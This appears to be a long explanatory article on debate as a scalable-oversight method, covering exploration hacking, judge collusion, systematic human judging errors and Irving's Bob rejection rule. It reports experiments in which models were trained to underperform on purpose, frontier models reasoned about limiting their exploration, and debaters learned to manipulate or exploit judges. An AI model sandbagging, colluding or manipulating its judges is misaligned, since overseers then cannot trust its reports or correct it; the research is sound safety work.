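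Jailbreaks complicate the search because, with enough optimisation, an attacker can find an input that makes almost any model say almost anything. Finding a bad context therefore does not prove that the model was avoiding something. One commenter suggested restricting the search to plausible inputs. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark for methods that make fluent changes to a prompt to trigger a chosen behaviour, and improved an existing method so that it balances fluency with success at triggering the behaviour. This helps researchers find inputs when they know what they are looking for, but in debate they may not know which counterargument is missing.

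### Is this most of the alignment problem?

A comment on UK AISI's web version of the safety case sketch argues that fully solving exploration hacking would be almost as hard as alignment itself. The commenter thinks ordinary methods could handle some cases at some levels of capability, but objects to relying on them for worst-case guarantees. For example, a model might know a password that people could check as soon as the model revealed it, but that no realistic amount of exploration would produce by accident. To rule out all such cases, developers would have to ensure that the model tells them everything it knows that they can verify. This would mean aligning the model to the goal of sharing that knowledge, and the commenter sees no clear reason why that should be much easier than alignment in general. Some of the knowledge might also be hard to translate into human concepts.

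The objection is convincing for worst-case guarantees, but the sketch needs only a weaker guarantee, because its η limits the average number of points a debater gives up. If a secret would change the outcome of one debate in ten million, a debater gives up at most about 0.0000001 points on average by keeping it, which even the strict limit above would allow. This is acceptable only in a low-stakes setting, since the debate that the secret would change might be an important one.

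The commenter's other points apply even if no model is hiding anything. The tree of possible arguments is exponentially large, so debaters could miss good strategies. Debaters may also keep improving indefinitely with more training. Suppose each doubling of training added 20 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The newer debater would beat the older one about 53% of the time, however long training had already lasted, and neither would ever be close to equilibrium. The commenter concludes that developers would need some other way to tell when training had drawn out what the model already knew.

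Irving partly agrees about the size of the problem. In the discussion of UK AISI's research agenda, he wrote that exploration hacking might be a larger fraction of inner alignment than he had thought, which he found encouraging because it might be tractable. The disagreement is about whether a clear objective makes the problem easier. Buhl and colleagues think it does, since their methods need only show that a model performs well against a known reward. But the password example suggests that a clear objective helps little when the model has knowledge that nobody else can get.

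Other commenters worried that the debaters would collude to deceive the judge. Marie Buhl replied that exploration guarantees are meant to address this. If a debater deliberately ignores a flaw in its opponent's argument, it could get more reward by pointing it out. Evidence that neither debater could gain much from other strategies is therefore evidence against this kind of collusion. Buhl added that the team did not yet know whether any of its ideas for obtaining such evidence would work. The sketch calls the lack of a robust method a major gap.

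Collusion that includes the judge is harder to rule out. If the judge ignores the flaw too, the debater gains nothing by mentioning it, so there is no forgone reward to detect. Buhl conceded the sketch barely addresses this, but thought a similar guarantee for the judge might work in principle. The judge model could also be much weaker than the debaters, and perhaps incapable of exploration hacking.

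### What experiments have found

Jang and colleagues published the first empirical study of exploration hacking in April 2026. They trained open models to underperform on chosen biology and programming tasks, then tried to restore the lost performance with reinforcement learning. This failed for some of the models. One passed about 20% of programming tests in the targeted situation and 65% otherwise, and further training hardly changed the 20% figure. Versions with weaker initial training regained their performance.

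The researchers could detect these models by monitoring their outputs or by adding random noise to their weights, which sometimes improved the suppressed performance. Supervised training on good examples restored performance on the programming tasks within about 100 steps, because the model no longer had to find the right behaviour itself. Jang and colleagues call the results encouraging but expected. Their models reasoned openly about underperforming, and such narrow training is easy to disturb.

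Supervised training is also less useful in the cases debate is meant for, where nobody has examples of correct superhuman work. Developers could use examples from a weaker trusted model, but Stastny and colleagues found that training on another model's outputs often substantially reduces capabilities. Redwood Research recommends training critics hard on flaws that people have planted or already know about. In *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, Redwood says it is "highly uncertain" how difficult prevention will be and expects the difficulty to vary between domains.

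Jang and colleagues found that frontier models that had not been trained to resist could reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they picked up this information from their surroundings than when the researchers put it in their instructions. The models showed no spontaneous tendency to behave this way. The study therefore shows that exploration hacking is possible, but not how likely it is in an ordinary training run.

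Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) tested the problem in debate. They trained a small critic model to accept false claims about health, using only questions it could answer correctly by itself, and then rewarded it for catching them. When the critic accepted a false health claim, a judge of strength c penalised it with probability c. The critic earned 1 point for catching a false claim and an average of 1 − c for accepting one, so catching them was always the better policy. But the critic lagged further behind an ordinary copy of the same model when the judge was weaker. Even with a perfect judge, the critic caught only 74% of the false claims after 6,380 training steps, up from 8% and still improving, while the ordinary copy had levelled off near 90%.

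In their other experiment, two copies of a model debated multiple-choice questions under instructions to underperform on health. Training restored their accuracy on other topics, but accuracy on health recovered much more slowly, and longer debates widened the gap. The researchers suspected collusion until they found that the debaters agreed with each other less on health questions. The judges were also penalising the attempts to underperform. Improvement on other topics had apparently stopped carrying over to health, which made up only about 14% of the training questions. When the researchers raised health's share to half, accuracy improved at the same rate on health and other topics.

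The models were small and answered quiz questions, and the researchers induced the bad behaviour themselves and did not test realistic remedies. The results still support Buhl and colleagues' choice of target. In a companion article, Brown and colleagues argue that unwanted behaviour can survive reinforcement learning because of ordinary flaws in the training, without any strategic effort by the model. A good measure of forgone reward would include such a failure, which a test for scheming might miss.

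The one attempt to train models on prover-estimator debate failed because of ordinary training difficulties. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages of text. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its starting point. Guan and Hou conclude that the mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn is structural rather than a matter of scale, but their evidence does not establish this. The models often failed to break a claim into related subclaims, the debates were shallow, and training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities instead of using the opposed rewards in the theorem. The experiment shows that training can fail to find an equilibrium that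 exists in theory, but not whether stronger models would do better.

UK AISI has tried to attract more researchers to these problems through the Alignment Project, a funding programme that began in July 2025. In its call for proposals, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, the project asks whether exploration hacking occurs in practice, how to measure it, and whether developers could prevent it by rewarding variety during training without making training much less efficient.

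In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, UK AISI announced the programme's first grants, chosen from more than 800 applications, and total funding of £27 million. The announcement describes plans rather than results, and none of the three projects it features is about exploration hacking. The most relevant one, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, concerns ordinary convergence. Its training method, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. The researchers plan to test whether they can use this to steer training away from simpler, misaligned solutions.

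## Human judges who are systematically wrong

The judge decides who earns the reward, so even at equilibrium the debaters will have learned to persuade that particular judge, including by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Random mistakes do little harm. If a judge rules for the wrong side 40% of the time at random, honest debaters still win 60% of their debates, and over thousands of debates training favours honesty. Voting also helps, because the majority of 101 judges who err independently at that rate is right about 98% of the time.

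Systematic mistakes are different because people make them the same way each time. A judge might err on only 1% of questions, but always in the same direction. A debater with a false claim can then break it into subclaims so that the judge gets every false one wrong. The opponent will lose whichever false subclaim they challenge. Further training makes the debater better at finding such questions, and a panel of judges who share the mistake will repeat it. Bowkis and colleagues warn of a similar effect in AI-written alignment research, where optimisation leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

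### Confirmation bias in people checking AI answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can check a model that is usually right. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final probability. Half the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

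GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the research questions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, people in both groups became more confident in its answer after doing their research. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took this as confirmation. Participants did show some discernment, moving less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

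The help itself was part of the problem, since experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's research questions on the items it got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The participants were also laypeople answering questions in difficult fields, and the main experiment had no debate. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model, the model alone scored 75%, people who chatted with it scored 69%, and people who also read one argument for each answer scored 73%.

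Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter than the others. This suggests that people answered what they knew and otherwise trusted the model. That strategy raises scores while the person and the model can each answer questions the other cannot, but it provides no oversight of a model that can answer every question better than its judge. Debate offers some protection against this deference, because a judge need not know which side the model would pick. But judges may guess which side that is, and their mistakes would then tend to match the model's.

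### Letting one debater overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), posted on 14 May 2025, Irving proposed a debate rule that allows for such mistakes. He models the human as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer:

H : X → ΔY.

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. Distributions are used because a person may answer the same question differently on different occasions.

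Debate imitates M, the computation too large to run, and M consults H at its endpoints. For debate to be safe, M(H) must be safe, so M has to work around whatever H gets wrong. Irving considers this a lot to ask. He starts instead from a simpler computation that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, and looks for rules that protect it from a limited number of systematic errors. The limit is an assumption about people:

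Pr over x ∼ μ that H is wrong on x ≤ ε_H.

Here μ is a distribution that gives the frequency of each question, ε_H is the human error fraction, and ε is the error rate of the trained system. The assumption limits how many errors humans make but doesn't specify which questions they get wrong. If developers know about some errors, they can deal with them in other ways.

The new rule is called Bob rejection. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a set of questions whose total weight under μ is at most ε_H. Whenever the human answers one of these questions during the debate, Bob may replace that answer with any answer he likes.

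If the assumption about people holds, one of the sets Bob can choose is the exact set of questions they get wrong. When Alice defends a false statement, Bob can choose that set and supply the correct answers, and her argument fails as it would before a judge who never erred. But when her statement is true, Bob can use the same power to replace correct answers with false ones. Alice can therefore win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size, so she may lose even when her statement is true.

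For example, let μ give equal weight to 10,000 questions and let ε_H be 1%, so that Bob can overrule the human on 100 of them. If Alice's argument has ten steps that must all hold, Bob can win by overruling the human on one step. If she has 300 separate pieces of evidence and needs only a majority, Bob can remove 100, but the remaining 200 are still a majority.

This result assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, Bob can reject only sets of questions he can describe efficiently, and people's errors may not form such a set. Irving suspected that something meaningful would still hold, "but not with confidence". He hoped to combine the rule with the work that became prover-estimator debate. The newer protocol by Li and colleagues still models human judgement as a black-box oracle, as they say all earlier debate theory did.

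### A frozen copy of Bob

Bob's set may contain far too many questions to list, so Irving uses an idea from cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent. After the debate starts with a question, the protocol saves a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff. It checks whether a question is in the set by asking Cliff whether to reject it, and resets Cliff after each answer so that earlier questions cannot influence later answers. Alice and Bob both know what Cliff will do.

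Before the debate, the protocol checks Cliff on questions drawn from μ. If ε_H is 1%, Cliff should reject no more than about 10 questions out of 1,000. If Cliff rejects 30, Bob is claiming too much. Once Cliff passes, Alice and Bob debate as usual, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Cliff has to decide on a policy before seeing Alice's argument, which is difficult because the argument might lead to any of a million endpoints and Cliff must already know which of them people would misjudge. Building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree might help, but Irving did not know how to do it. The same questions can come up in different branches, so the protocol cannot simply give each branch its own share of the 1%.

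### Familiar questions and the questions debate asks

The assumption about human error also depends on the choice of μ. It could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge, which can be very different.

Suppose people err on 1% of natural questions, but debate asks those questions 90 times as often as they occur naturally. People then err on 90% of the questions they are asked. In general, let ν be the induced distribution and W the set of questions people get wrong. If debate asks no question more than C times as often as it occurs naturally, then

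ν(W) = Σ ν(x) ≤ C Σ μ(x) ≤ C ε_H,

where both sums run over the questions in W. To keep the error rate at or below 5% when ε_H is 1%, this bound needs a C of 5 or less. If debate asks a question that never occurs naturally, no finite C exists and the bound provides no protection.

Measuring errors against the induced distribution avoids this multiplication, and developers can observe that distribution by running the trained debaters. But they would have to assume that people rarely err on questions chosen by two skilled opponents, and the distribution would shift as the debaters improved. Irving notes that the limit on human error is still an assumption with either choice.

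Bob rejection partly solves the problem if μ is the natural distribution. Bob can reject the whole 1% that people get wrong, even if it makes up 90% of the debate. He can also reject questions that never occur naturally without penalty. With ideal debaters the method remains safe, but Alice can win only with arguments that rest mostly on familiar questions. In the discussion of UK AISI's safety case sketch, Irving said that this was the aim, and that the protocol should report uncertainty when debate moves too far from questions that people usually get right. He said that if important questions force debate to move that far, the protocol will not be competitive, meaning that developers would get more useful work from less cautious methods.

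### Measuring human error

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, asked in a comment on Irving's post how anyone could verify ε_H by experiment. For many important questions, there are no true answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving offered two partial solutions. In some cases, a larger team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers. If developers know μ, which he says is hard, they can sample questions from it and compare ordinary judges' answers with the team's. If the two disagreed on 30 out of 1,000 questions, developers might estimate a 3% error rate, although they would miss every mistake the team also made.

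Irving also suggested that developers raise ε_H until the system stops making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it a little. He said this option "isn't amazing" but expected developers to set many safety parameters this way. It provides as much protection as the task allows, which may not be enough. If the system stops being useful when ε_H reaches 2% and people err on 5% of questions, the guarantee fails and the procedure doesn't reveal the failure.

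In a recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Their accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Even after reading a debate, people were wrong on 42% of the questions. The error rate depends heavily on the questions, and the researchers deliberately wrote tempting false answers, so this result does not estimate ε_H for ordinary questions. However, a debater would also look for tempting falsehoods.

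Dai used an analogy to raise another difficulty. In it, an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually halt replaces the human, and μ covers all programs evenly. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program halts. The oracle's answers about related programs could help Alice, but those programs are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overrule all of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle. Dai asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the question, and in the version with Cliff he does.

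Irving's reply did not address the analogy, which describes a real drawback. If questions about one specialised topic make up 0.5% of μ and ε_H is 1%, Bob can overrule every human answer on that topic. Developers could restrict μ to the topic, but would then need to know how often people err on it. Stability, the condition in prover-estimator debate, concerns only the subclaims that an argument uses. Li and colleagues relate it to a similar condition, under which a conclusion that survives the corruption of any 5% of its subclaims has a ρ of at most about 20. Surviving that corruption is less demanding than surviving the loss of every answer on the topic.

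Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thought that a single number was too crude to describe human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or being manipulated, and error rates also vary with the person and the task. Some of these causes produce mostly random errors, while manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. Dearnaley would have AI systems study how human feedback goes wrong, which requires a system aligned well enough to try to do that research properly. *Can we trust the judge* more modestly proposes building known cognitive biases into adversarial training and using signal detection theory to measure a judge's ability to tell true from false separately from any general tendency to say yes.

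Dearnaley's criticism exposes an ambiguity in the model. A person might answer a question correctly in a neutral setting but wrongly after reading a manipulative argument. To represent this, x has to include everything the judge has read, and μ then has to reflect how often people naturally encounter arguments written by a superhuman debater, which is almost never.

### Philosophy and the limits of old theories

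In the discussion of the UK AISI sketch, Dai's deeper worry was that debate could present human judges, or models that simulate them, with questions far from human experience, even during training. A person facing a new kind of question might give a confused answer or need a long time for philosophical reflection. A debater might also find an input that works on the person like a jailbreak.

Irving broadly agreed. He suggested that people could formalise part of a subject, check the formal rules using questions they understand, and then rely on those rules instead of fresh human judgements. Dai replied that nobody can quickly become confident in a formal answer to a philosophical problem. He gave the examples of decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, and Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction. Both looked good at first but turned out to have flaws.

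Irving thought that these theories, like Newtonian physics, had held up over time and were reliable over a wide range despite being wrong in general. Dai replied that an AI system that answered physics questions with Newtonian physics could be disastrous, especially if it had adversaries, and that nobody can formally say where the philosophical theories hold.

In his answer, Irving supposed that people know theory A, while the AI systems have discovered a better theory B that they cannot convey even through debate. People still know the range of speeds and sizes over which they have tested A. Debate might therefore establish that a question lies outside that range, even if it could not establish B's answer. The systems would decline such questions and remain useful for questions within the range.

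Irving called the result a capability cap, because the AI systems know B but people cannot use it. He admitted that this is acceptable only if nobody needs B to succeed. In a contest between several AI systems where B gave a decisive advantage, the cautious side would lose. Dai still thought decision theory was far more confusing than the analogy implied. A third participant argued that ethics and decision theory have no ground truth, and that deciding what people want there is a separate problem from making debate work.

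### Debaters who manipulate the judge

One commenter on the UK AISI sketch doubted that two superhuman debaters would teach the judge subtle truths, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead. The team replied that it was also unsure, but that recursive debate should favour honesty more than ordinary human debate does, because a debater can lose on a single inconsistency or manipulative move and cannot hide it among many claims.

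In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tactics influence people. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's arguments using extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's attachment to what they hear first. Each of 369 participants read one debate, chose a culprit and received a bonus if they were right.

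The tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers had the honest side use them as often as the dishonest side, so the shift measures persuasion, not accuracy. Estimates for the four individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

The design probably makes debate look weaker than it is. Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon, and such rebuttals are debate's main defence. They also kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six language-model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. However, a trained debater would make a similar selection over far more attempts. Only one side used the tactics, so the experiment cannot show whether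 they cancel out when both sides use them.

Training experiments have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

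In a theoretical paper, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) call this exploitation "judge hacking" and suggest diverse juries as a partial remedy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* includes an early test of the idea. The accuracy of people's combined votes, weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Panels of seven AI judges, drawn from five different models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the debate, but panels of copies of one model did not improve. When three copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The debaters in these tests argued for assigned positions and had not been trained to look for a falsehood that the whole jury would believe.
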